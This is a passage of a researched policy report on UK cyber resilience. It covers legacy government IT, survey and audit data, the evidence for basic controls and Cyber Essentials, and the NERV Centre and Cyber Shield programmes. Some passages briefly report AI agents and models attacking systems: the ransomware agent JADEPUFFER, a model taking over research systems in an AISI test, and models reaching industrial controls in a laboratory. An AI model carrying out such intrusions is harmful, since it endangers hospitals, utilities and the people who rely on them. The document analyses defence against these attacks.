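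However, GovAssure, the most careful inspection of government computers, left out legacy systems because many of the controls it checks cannot be applied to them. These were the machines Horne complained about, and the National Audit Office had to rely on departments' own risk assessments of them, which contained little detail. The audit office concluded that the government did not know how vulnerable its old systems were, or how well departments had isolated them from the rest of their networks.

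### How many old systems there are

Twenty-seven departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. The Central Digital and Data Office, which then led the government's digital work, used the departments' risk information to rate 63 of these systems red, meaning that problems were both likely and serious. The table shows how far departments had funded plans to deal with the risks by patching, modernising or replacing the systems.

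| Funding of the plan | Red-rated systems (63) | Other legacy systems (165) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 78% | 36% |
| Partial | 17% | 14% |
| None, no plan or status unknown | 5% | 50% |

Of the 228 systems, 120 lacked a fully funded plan. Departments had put the worst systems first, which was sensible when money was short. But an attacker can enter through a minor old system and move on to an important one, so the half of the remaining systems that lacked such a plan could still endanger the worst ones.

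MPs followed up the audit in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). DIGIT reports that the committee put the number of legacy systems at 319 in January 2025, up 91 in ten months. Some systems may have become outdated in that time, but departments had probably also found old ones they had missed. Dunton's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* (2025) reports that the committee called the centre of government's grip on the subject "unacceptable". Computer Weekly's *Government will miss cyber resiliency targets, MPs warn* (2025) reports that the committee also expected the government to miss its 2025 target for cyber resilience.

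Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy chief information security officer, told the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026) that about 28% of the government's technology is legacy. POST gives the same percentage for the whole public sector. By coincidence, the share of legacy systems that are red-rated is also 28% (63 of 228), so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The science department, DSIT, holds a more detailed list. In February 2026 it asked MPs to keep the list confidential to avoid attracting attackers, according to *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the department's letter. The list scores each system from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, such as expired contracts, missing skills and known vulnerabilities. It omits the Ministry of Defence and every organisation that did not reply, and the department did not update it in 2025.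 The scores measure how outdated a system is but not how much depends on it.

In May 2026, the department moved the date for a better measure of legacy systems' cost from January to the autumn, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a second *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). In September, another senior official said that departments' GovAssure scores were rising every year but not fast enough to match the threat (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*).

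### Old technology is not cheap

The government estimated that in 2019 it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget, or more than £2 billion, on keeping legacy systems running. Departments saved money only by postponing the larger cost of replacing these systems, and meanwhile they paid to maintain them.

Horne's claim that organisations put off the work is better supported. After the 2021 Spending Review, departments received £1.3 billion for cyber security and legacy technology. They funded the most urgent security work, but some later cut back their programmes sharply to pay for other things. They also struggled to hire. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, who cost at least twice as much as permanent civil servants.

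The problem is also old. The National Audit Office's *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* warned departments about it using figures from 2011–12, when systems handling hundreds of billions of pounds in taxes and pensions were already ageing.

The attack on the British Library shows the harm such a delay can do. In October 2023 a ransomware gang stole and encrypted the library's data, destroyed some of its servers and demanded about £600,000, which the library did not pay. The library later concluded that its old technology had made the attack worse. The outdated network design let the attackers reach more systems, the old applications left more personal data on the network, and many programs would not run on modern servers, which slowed the recovery. The library was still rebuilding in January 2025. This is much better evidence for Horne's argument than a count of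 old machines, because the library traced specific damage to its old technology. But it is one case, and the library says little about whether newer systems would have kept the gang out.

The government cannot say exactly how much it spends on modernisation. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) put the public sector's spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year but found the data inadequate. The government replied in October that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital transformation, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Those systems may themselves be outdated. Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026) reports that auditors warned that outdated systems were hampering financial management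 across government.

### Hospitals, councils and Scotland

The 2025 audit did not assess the NHS, councils or private companies, but an older audit did look at hospitals. After the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts in 2017, the National Audit Office reported that inspectors had visited 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and that none had passed. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. They were vulnerable because the trusts had not installed a patch released two months earlier, rather than because the computers were too old to receive one.

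More recently, the think tank Re:State described a trust, probably an NHS one, that had found 371 legacy systems, according to City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*. One trust is very unlikely to have more outdated technology than all the central departments, which counted 319 systems between them. The trust probably counted individual programs and devices, while the departments counted whole systems. Adding such figures together will mean very little until everyone uses the same definition.

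Most of the public evidence on outdated technology in councils comes from cyberattacks. Brunton-Spall told the Lords that ransomware had disabled councils' social care systems and left staff without information they needed to protect vulnerable people. In 2024 the data protection regulator reprimanded Hackney Council over a 2020 ransomware attack, citing missed patches and an insecure password on a dormant account, both of which can also occur on modern equipment.

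In the Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026), 78% of the public sector organisations surveyed had a plan for responding to an attack, another 19% had a plan with limitations, and 3% had none. Thirty per cent had no arrangement with a specialist company that could help in an emergency, so they would have to find one while their systems were down.

The Scottish results seem better than those of GovAssure, which found that response planning was weak, but organisations reported the Scottish figures themselves, whereas reviewers checked most of the GovAssure results. A plan on paper would satisfy the Scottish question but might still fail an inspection. The chapter on incidents also has no figures on legacy technology, so it is better evidence of readiness for an attack than of "tech on the cheap".

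### Water, energy and other private operators

Regulators assess many operators of essential services against the same NCSC framework that GovAssure uses, but the results normally stay confidential. Utilities usually list cyber attack as a major risk in their annual reports without disclosing how many unsupported controllers they run or how long they take to install patches.

This secrecy makes sense because a list of a water company's weakest equipment would help an attacker. But regulators could publish totals for a whole sector without naming any company, much as the auditors did for departments. Without them, the public cannot tell whether Horne's charge is fair to water and power companies.

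Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture told the National Resilience Committee that resilience varies enormously. He considered banks relatively mature because regulators supervise them heavily, and thought telecoms companies were improving under a recent security law. He said large firms often inherit a complicated mix of systems by buying other companies, then put too little effort into simplifying it. Accenture sells such simplification work, but his account matches Horne's description of technology piled on technology.

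### What businesses say about themselves

The main survey is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) assessed the results in March 2026 and, according to DSIT, found them clear and insightful.

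In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, the same as a year earlier and down from 50% the year before that. About half of these victims had experienced only phishing. Ransomware affected 1% of businesses, down from 3%. That is roughly 14,000 firms, compared with the 317 ransomware reports the NCSC received in 2024. However, the estimate is based on about twenty firms in the sample. The interviews also ended before AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026.

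Most businesses said they had the cheaper protections:

| Control | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% | 63% |
| Secure backups in the cloud | 74% | 57% |
| Password policy | 74% | 56% |
| Network firewall | 74% | 45% |
| Limits on administrator rights | 73% | 65% |
| Two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | 47% | 38% |
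| Protected connection for remote staff | 36% | 17% |
| Monitoring of users | 30% | 31% |

The lower half of the table is more worrying than the upper half, because attackers often log in with stolen passwords. Only 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers. One of these areas is prompt patching, and in earlier surveys only about a third of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days.

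Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share that requires two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year. But among those with 10 to 49 employees, the share with a continuity plan that covers cyber security fell from 53% to 44%.

Five per cent of businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate, up from 3%, and the share among large businesses rose from 21% to 35%. Nationally, 5% would be about 70,000 businesses, but a count of valid certificates would be more reliable, because a certificate lasts only a year and respondents may not know that theirs has lapsed. Lacking a certificate doesn't prove neglect, since a large company may follow a more demanding standard, and these figures don't measure whether certification reduces harm.

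When interviewers asked businesses where they had looked for advice, only 1% named the NCSC without prompting. Horne's message to boards is still far from reaching most businesses, although every large business in the sample said that its senior managers gave cyber security a high priority.

### Why the audit and the survey differ

The survey probably overstates how many firms have each control, because interviewers have to accept the answers they are given, perhaps from a manager who assumes that the IT supplier takes care of backups. An inspector could ask to see the list of machines and the record of the last test. The survey probably also understates attacks, because firms cannot report the ones they failed to notice. Better detection may explain some of the difference between large businesses, 69% of which reported an attack, and the smallest, 42% of which did.

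The survey is broader than GovAssure and used a random sample, so its 43% figure can be generalised to the wider population, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. GovAssure's results can't be generalised to the whole government, let alone the economy, because organisations chose which systems to submit for the 58 checks.

Neither method covers the operators that matter most for the 2028 forecast well. The survey excludes councils, NHS hospitals and all other public bodies except schools, colleges and universities. It includes private utilities but groups them with manufacturers. Its sample had only 155 large businesses, so very few can have been operators of critical infrastructure.

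### Why old equipment stays

Industrial equipment outlasts the software that runs it. Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and ended normal support in 2025, while a pump or turbine and its controls may work for decades. An operator that bought a machine with current software can therefore have a legacy system halfway through the machine's life, even if it maintained everything properly. If the maker never wrote a newer version of the control program, replacing the computer may also mean replacing equipment that still works.

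Some systems can rarely be shut down for updates. A water treatment plant runs day and night, and its staff may get only a few planned shutdowns to install and test updates. A hospital may also need the manufacturer's approval before updating a scanner.

Budgets add to the delay. POST cites a 2025 government review, which found that funding decisions usually favoured programmes with quick, predictable returns. A new system that prevents an attack produces no visible return. Departments also have separate limits for investment and day-to-day spending, and some had money to buy equipment but not enough to run it.

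Utilities face a different problem, because price controls can reward them for delaying replacements. Regulators limit what water companies and energy networks can charge, usually for about five years at a time, and let them keep part of any saving. In an invented example, a company puts off a £4 million replacement for five years and keeps half of the money. The old system brings a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost the company £10 million and its customers £50 million. Over five years, the expected loss is about £1 million for the company and £5 million for customers. The company gains by waiting because it keeps £2 million, but the total expected loss is greater than the £4 million saved. Regulators know about this problem, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, has given networks separate cyber security money that they must return if they do not spend it.

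Software sellers lose even less than the operators. Standard contracts limit what a seller owes after an attack, though some reformers want to change this. A seller that ends support for an old product may also gain a customer for the new one. When Danfoss ended support for its old refrigeration controllers, the shops that kept using them bore the risk.

Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) argues that without stronger regulation and incentives, many companies will keep treating security as a cost burden. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that directors haven't understood the danger, since much of the damage from an attack may fall on people outside the company, as it did in the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

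### The operators' side

Some delays have little to do with money. Poireault reports that the government now scans thousands of public bodies for weaknesses visible from outside and alerts the people who can fix them. The typical time to fix flaws in internet domains fell from about 50 days to eight, without central officials ordering anyone to act. Breandán Knowlton-Hung, who described the service, said that staff in the government's roughly 465 organisations often couldn't follow earlier instructions because of their budgets, their systems or other risks they had to manage, not because they refused.

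Replacing old technology can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. Brunton-Spall warned the Lords that attempts to fix legacy technology can lead to outages. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many had trouble using their accounts, although no hacker was involved. The bank did not return to normal until December, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A manager might therefore reasonably keep an old system that works, at least until someone has thoroughly tested its replacement.

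Operators can also point out that others asked them to save money. Ministers told departments to find savings while inflation was raising their costs, and utility regulators set prices assuming that companies will become more efficient every year. A small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that, because of the economy, it could not say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems". Horne said that the country had "collectively" got away with cheap technology, and on this evidence "collectively" should include the ministers who cut the budgets and the customers who paid lower bills.

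## Whether basic security and replacing old systems would work

Most of the NCSC's advice in November 2026 was similar to its earlier guidance. The agency wrote in the review that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", but Horne again blamed technical debt and missing basic protections, as O'Flaherty (2026) reported in *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. He said in his speech that far too many organisations and supply chains rest on "weak technology and operational foundations", according to Claims Journal's *UK Cyber Chief Warns Firms ‘Willfully Blind’ to Hacking Risk* (2026). Ministers had sent business leaders much the same message in an open letter in May. They warned that AI was speeding up attacks, but that these often still targeted unpatched systems, weak credentials and poor governance, according to DSIT's (2026) summary.

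The table condenses the NCSC's speech, review and standing guidance into seven jobs, in a practical order with the quick and cheap ones mostly at the top. In a typical ransomware attack, the criminals get in, take over more powerful accounts, spread, copy data, destroy the backups and then lock the files.

| Job | Stage it interrupts | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| List every system and device | None directly, but the other jobs depend on it | The list omits equipment that a contractor installed years ago |
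| Take off the internet whatever need not be there | Getting in | An engineer reconnects a device for convenience |
| Install patches | Getting in, spreading | The backlog grows, or no patch exists |
| Strengthen log-ins and limit administrator rights | Getting in, taking over accounts, spreading | A few old accounts still need only a password, or staff keep powers they needed once |
| Keep backups that an attacker cannot reach | Destroying the backups | The backup system accepts the same passwords as everything else |
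| Rehearse running without computers | None, but it limits the harm once files are locked | The only copy of the plan is on a locked computer |
| Replace what nobody can secure | Getting in, spreading | The old system stays switched on beside the new one |

### Finding equipment and taking it offline

Researchers have hardly ever tested these measures by randomly choosing which companies get them. Most of the evidence comes from insurers, security companies and investigations of individual attacks.

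The evidence that organisations should keep a list of their equipment comes mainly from security failures. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax told its staff to patch a serious flaw, but its scans missed a vulnerable customer website. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Senate investigators later found that Equifax had no complete list of its systems. One case cannot show how much a list reduces risk, but a company is unlikely to patch or disconnect a machine it doesn't know it has.

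The American insurer Coalition scans its customers' systems from outside and compares the results with their claims. In its 2024 claims report, customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to have made a claim in 2023 as those without one. Larger firms are probably more likely both to own such a firewall and to be attacked, so the device itself may account for only part of the difference.

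Most organisations cannot disconnect everything from the internet. The Cisco device is itself a security product, and many firms need it online so that staff can work from home. The attackers in Poland also got in through devices that combined a firewall with remote access. The refrigeration controllers in the French supermarkets were easier to secure, because a protected connection would have been enough.

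### Patches, log-ins and administrator rights

In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Organisations that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer an incident as those that did not, but only 24% patched that quickly. A company that patches within a week probably does many other things well, so patching alone is likely to reduce the risk by less than this comparison suggests, and it does not stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

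The best numbers in the field are for multi-factor log-in, usually two-factor authentication. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft examined business accounts with suspicious activity and estimated that multi-factor log-in cut the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. The study was observational, but it compared accounts that attackers were plausibly trying to enter, which removes much of the difference between careful and careless users.

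Marsh McLennan found a far smaller benefit for whole organisations. Those that used multi-factor log-in widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer an incident. Both results can be right, because an attacker often needs just one account. If a company protects 490 of its 500 accounts, and each of the other ten has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one is 40%. An AI agent that tries every account is well suited to finding those ten.

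The type of second proof of identity matters too. In 2019, Google researchers and academic colleagues studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped all the automated attempts and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. No attacker in the study got past a physical security key.

Limiting administrator rights restricts what attackers can do once they have got in. A receptionist's account, for example, should not be able to switch off security software on every computer in a hospital. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, long maintained that limiting administrator rights, patching applications, patching operating systems, and letting only approved programs run could together have stopped at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with. Experts reached that figure by judging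 past cases, so they could not observe whether the attackers would have found another route. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of limiting administrator rights from that of the other three measures.

### Backups and working on paper

In 2024 the security company Sophos published a survey of 2,974 IT and security staff whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. Ninety-four per cent said the attackers had tried to reach the backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded.

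| | Backups compromised | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|
| Median recovery cost | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Recovered within a week | 26% | 46% |
| Paid the ransom | 67% | 36% |

The eightfold difference in cost surely exaggerates the benefit of good backups, since attackers who reach the backups have usually taken over much of the network as well. But the difference is large and the mechanism is simple, so backups probably account for some of it. The AI agent JADEPUFFER failed to save its own decryption key, so only backups could have restored its victim's data. Backups do not help against criminals who only threaten to publish stolen data.

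An organisation can also have backups and be unable to use them. The British Library had secure copies of its digital collections when a gang attacked it in 2023, but for a long time it lacked working servers to restore them to. The NCSC published principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups in the same month as the attack, according to the agency's 2024 review. A company can find a problem like the library's in advance only by restoring a whole system as a test, which takes staff time and spare machines.

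The evidence for rehearsals is the thinnest. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff ran plants by hand and worked from printed orders while specialists restored the computers from backups. The company refused to pay the ransom but still lost hundreds of millions of kroner, and some factories could do much less by hand than others. At the blood laboratory Synnovis, working on paper was too slow to replace the computers.

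The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 left some services offline and gave Britain a new reason to rehearse. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called that attack "AI-enabled", Ingham reports. For small firms, Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026) cites an ESET survey of 500 businesses in which the average respondent took more than four weeks to identify and recover from a breach, so a plan that covers two days without computers would not be enough.

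### What Cyber Essentials covers

Cyber Essentials is a government certification scheme based on this sort of advice and intended to be affordable for small firms. The NCSC calls it the minimum standard for organisations of all sizes. Its five technical controls are firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware. A firm assesses itself for the basic certificate, while an outside auditor tests its systems for the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus.

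The controls cover patching, exposure, log-ins and administrator rights. The scheme also makes firms remove unsupported software or separate it from the certified systems. But it recommends backups without requiring them, and it does not test whether a firm can work without computers. A firm can therefore hold a certificate and have no way to recover from ransomware.

Cyber Essentials is deliberately limited to a narrow threat, which the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes as an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. The scheme's designers rejected many further controls because each one would have made it harder and more expensive to follow.

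Within those limits, the controls seem to work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, was the first evaluation of the scheme's effectiveness and found that the controls worked well against remote attacks using off-the-shelf tools. An earlier Lancaster University report, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, found that the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities tested, a figure the UK government repeated in its own evaluation. Because the researchers assessed the controls rather than the firms using them, differences in how careful owners are could not skew the results. But the studies did not measure how well busy firms maintain the controls, and the attacks predate AI agents. The Lancaster report also advised small firms to avoid "at all costs" products with flaws that nobody could mitigate, an early version of Horne's argument for replacing old systems.

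### The 92% figure

Ministers prefer another figure, based on insurance claims. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, published in October 2024, Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. She presented this as proof that the scheme improves security. The method behind the figure does not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know which insurers supplied the data, how many claims it included, or which uncertified firms were used for comparison.

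The figure had also changed quickly. The government's evaluation cited a 2023 NCSC estimate of 80% fewer claims, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). For every 100 claims by uncertified firms, the same number of certified firms would have made 20 on the older figure and 8 on the newer one. The five controls were the same, so the change probably comes from a small number of claims or different data.

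The larger problem is that careful firms may be more likely to get certified and also suffer fewer attacks. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the claim rates will be 1.4% for certified firms and 4.2% for uncertified ones. Certified firms would still be 67% less likely to make a claim.

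Selection on that scale would explain only part of the 92%. The controls would still have to prevent about three quarters of the certified firms' remaining claims. Free insurance, which CyberSmart notes often comes with a certificate, may also distort the figure. A small firm with a free policy may forget it has one or find the cover too small to be worth a claim. A firm that buys its own policy may do so because it knows it is at risk.

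The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* contain a more persuasive example. The wealth manager St James's Place asked more than 2,800 partner firms to certify at the audited level, and incidents fell by around 80%. Because the firms were asked to certify, the result is much less likely to reflect unusually careful firms volunteering. But there was no comparison group, and the firms may have received other help or reported incidents differently afterwards.

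The government's evaluation surveyed 606 current and lapsed users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, so it can show what users think. CyberSmart reports that 80% agreed certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but people who have paid for a certificate are not neutral about it.

The controls probably prevent a large share of ordinary internet attacks on firms that maintain them, though less than 92%. That would still be good value for a small firm that can meet the standard without buying much new equipment.

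### A cheaper certificate

On the day of Horne's speech, the government cut the price of the basic certificate by 75% for small and medium-sized firms, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) adds that some suppliers of large companies will get the certificate free. The discount covers a firm's first certification, according to EconoTimes.

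*UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) puts the discount scheme's fund at £2.4 million. The discount is worth between £240 and £375 per firm, so the fund would cover about 6,400 to 10,000 certificates if none went on administration. The UK has around 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses.

Take-up has risen from a low base. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the scheme issued a record 61,430 certificates, 46,245 of them basic and 15,185 audited. A firm needs the basic certificate before it can get the audited one, so they probably went to about 46,000 organisations. The government's breaches survey implied a much higher figure, roughly 70,000, so some respondents seem to have been wrong about whether they were certified.

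Nearly three quarters of the basic certificates were renewals, so about 12,000 were new. The fund would therefore pay for fewer firms than joined at full price the year before, and some firms that take the discount would have joined without it. The fee is also a small part of the cost for a firm that has to replace unsupported computers to pass.

The government could at least use the scheme to test whether the controls work. If 10,000 firms applied and it could fund only 5,000, it could choose them by lottery and compare the two groups a year later. If ransomware hit 1% of firms a year and the controls halved that rate, about 50 unfunded firms and 25 funded ones would be hit, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The gap would narrow somewhat if firms that lost the lottery paid for a certificate themselves.

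### Which measures survive a faster attacker

Some protections work without anyone having to react. An AI agent cannot reach a disconnected backup drive, however fast it works, and it cannot attack a controller over the internet if the controller is not connected. Security keys and accounts with limited permissions also work when no staff are on duty.

Monitoring depends on having people available to respond quickly. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over the research systems, which is less than the 16 hours a hospital goes unwatched if its security staff leave at 5pm and return at 9am. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models reached industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, too fast even for many teams that work through the night. Software can disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds, but it will sometimes disconnect the wrong one, so an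 operator may not want to use it in an intensive care unit.

Patching by hand also depends on people. If equipment needs testing before each update, the organisation has to rely on keeping attackers from reaching it.

Attackers with AI can also make more attempts, which weakens protections that work only most of the time. If text-message codes stop 76% of targeted attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that they stop ten in a row is about 6%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an employee who spots one trick may spot the next, but the chance of stopping every attempt still falls as attempts increase. Security keys are much better against repeated attempts, although an attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to take over a session after the employee logs in.

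Keeping a list of equipment gives partial protection. If staff update the list once a year, it won't include a server that a contractor connects between updates, while attackers can scan the whole internet every day. Organisations can run the same scans on their own systems.

### When replacement is worth the money

The advice is hardest to apply to old systems. Brunton-Spall said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that it is "very difficult to add those basic controls" to legacy technology. An organisation can either isolate such a system or replace it.

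An operator can choose between isolating an old system and replacing it by comparing the net gains, as in this example with invented figures. A breach through the old system would cost £4 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is £200,000 a year. Isolating the system costs £60,000 a year and cuts the risk by 60%, which saves £120,000 a year, a net gain of £60,000. Replacing it costs £150,000 a year, spread over the life of the new system, and cuts the risk by 80%, which saves £160,000 a year, a net gain of only £10,000.

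| Yearly risk of a breach | Net gain from isolation | Net gain from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −£36,000 | −£118,000 |
| 5% | £60,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% | £180,000 | £170,000 |
| 11.25% | £210,000 | £210,000 |
| 20% | £420,000 | £490,000 |

Replacement prevents an extra 20% of the expected loss and costs an extra £90,000. With a potential loss of £4 million, it is the better choice when the yearly risk is above 11.25%, because 20% of £4 million multiplied by the risk is then more than £90,000. When the risk is below 2.5%, neither option saves as much as it costs, and the organisation would do better to spend its money on something else.

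AI could change this calculation in several ways, most obviously by raising the risk of attack. If AI agents doubled the yearly risk from 5% to 10%, isolation would still be slightly better than replacement, but at 15% replacement would be better.

AI could also make isolation less effective. Separations between networks tend to have forgotten gaps, such as a maintenance connection that was never closed, and an AI agent that keeps searching may find them. If isolation cut the risk by only 40%, replacement would become the better choice at a risk of about 5.6%. Replacement may also get cheaper, because AI models can help programmers understand and rewrite old code. If it cost £100,000 a year instead of £150,000, and isolation still cut the risk by 60%, the two options would be equal at a risk of 5%.

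These sums include only the organisation's own losses. If a breach cost customers and suppliers another £4 million, replacement would be better for the country at any risk above about 5.6%, but the organisation would still prefer isolation until the risk reached 11.25%. Between those two levels, advice alone is unlikely to persuade it to replace its systems.

Nobody knows the yearly risk for a particular hospital scanner or pumping station to within a few percentage points, so an operator should not treat the 11.25% as a precise threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumption a decision depends on. An operator that would make the same decision at a yearly risk of 5% or 20% can make it without settling the disagreement over AI forecasts.

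### Horne's renewal plan

Horne's deadline of "Monday lunch" for a renewal programme that reports to the board gave a board enough time to put someone in charge and ask for a list of old systems, but not to replace any of them. Large replacements often take years, and the end of 2028 was only about two years away when he spoke. Most renewal programmes that start now will therefore do little to prevent the attack the NCSC forecast.

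A sensible plan would isolate the worst systems first and replace them later, in an order based on what depends on each one. It would also keep each old system available until its replacement has proved reliable, to avoid a failure like TSB's. Reporting to the board would mean that directors had to approve each delay knowingly. But the reports could become routine and go unquestioned, particularly if no director understands the technology.

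Ingham reports that Horne advised the public to install phone updates, add a second log-in step to accounts and keep copies of important files. "It will be bumpy," he said, but he thought the country could get through it.

### Determined states

A sceptic could object that these measures are aimed at ordinary criminals, while RUSI reported that the NCSC linked about three quarters of its infrastructure cases to hostile states. A state can spend years on one target, buy or discover zero-days, or get in through a trusted supplier. In the 2026 review's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more*, the NCSC made only the modest claim that the basics are the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks".

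States often don't need advanced techniques. Before the NCSC existed, its forerunner CESG investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that a capable actor was behind each one. Yet according to the NCSC, the techniques were ordinary, and one or more of five basic controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Those controls became Cyber Essentials. The Australian figure of 85% also concerned targeted intrusions, and the suspected Russian state hackers in Poland relied heavily on default passwords.

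This evidence shows what states did when they had easy ways in. A state without them can try a more expensive method, and investigators may never notice the attacks that succeed. Basic security therefore makes attacks slower and more expensive, and limits how many targets a state can attack at once, but it will not keep a well-funded intelligence service out of a power company for ever.

Backups and rehearsals help regardless of how the attacker got in. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered quickly because of them, although its operators could not keep intruders off a network that another company ran.

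## Government programmes and new law

In late October 2026, ten days before Horne's speech, the Treasury announced £130 million for AI cyber defence. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports that £70 million will go to a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre and £60 million to Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. Parliament was close to passing a new cyber security law, and ministers had promised further rules. Most of these measures will probably come too late to make much difference to the likelihood of the forecast attack by 2028.

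### The NERV Centre

The NERV Centre will use AI tools to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, building on existing NCSC projects. The government has already tried this on its own systems in Project Dromos and other projects. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots helped departments find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities.

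Private infrastructure will be harder to check and repair than the systems in the pilots, where the government could read its own code and tell its own staff to fix it. A water company often runs control software that belongs to a supplier, and the company and the NERV Centre may both be unable to read the code. The centre can scan machines that face the internet, but it can't see a pump controller behind a firewall unless the company gives it access. The NCSC can't demand that access, and testing a flaw on someone else's computer without permission can be a crime, so the centre will probably need consent for anything beyond simple scans.

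Funding is unlikely to limit the search for flaws. The government's first AI search cost about £32 per finding in model fees. If checking each finding costs £200 in staff time, £70 million would pay for about 300,000 findings. But a hospital trust that can test and install 40 updates a month could not act on most of its share of them.

Several critics have made this point. Galbraith called it a readiness problem. In *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026), Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ said that advanced defences won't help much if preventable weaknesses remain. The NCSC has acknowledged the problem, writing in July that many organisations were failing to meet the aims of its assessment framework.

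Some evidence suggests that the government can achieve a lot without new powers by alerting the right people. Public bodies fixed flaws in their internet domains much faster once the government began scanning for them and telling those responsible. But changing a setting can often fix a domain, while repairing a flaw in a pump controller may have to wait for a shutdown.

The centre could still do useful work before 2028, because outside scanning already exists and the government's pilots took only weeks. Its most valuable early discoveries might be forgotten controllers with default passwords, like those in the French supermarkets, and finding them takes very little AI.

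### Who builds and runs Cyber Shield

NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme as building "agentic detection, analysis and response". According to Martin, the agents will come from security firms and open-source programmers and will work inside organisations around the country, with the NCSC supplying intelligence about threats and the underlying platform. Each organisation is supposed to control its own agents. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Dan Jarvis, then security minister, explained the reliance on industry by saying that companies have a speed and engineering talent that government cannot replicate.

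If an account at a hospital logs in at 3am and starts changing the backup settings, a "blue", or defensive, agent might suspend the account, block the outside address used to log in and pass that address to agents at other hospitals. A "red" agent would have attacked the hospital beforehand, with permission, to find weaknesses an intruder could use.

The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Automated repair of flaws will come later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. This order makes sense because the NCSC already does some of the blocking. Since 2017 it has run a service that stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious addresses. The harder parts include building reliable AI that can explain its decisions and agents that can work together across organisations. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency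 plans AI shield for critical networks*, reports that several elements need further research.

The agents will also need good information about the systems they protect. IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* lists data, identity and regulatory compliance among the foundations the NCSC considers necessary. An operator without a complete list of its machines cannot tell an agent which ones belong on the network, so the operators with the most neglected technology will find Cyber Shield hardest to use.

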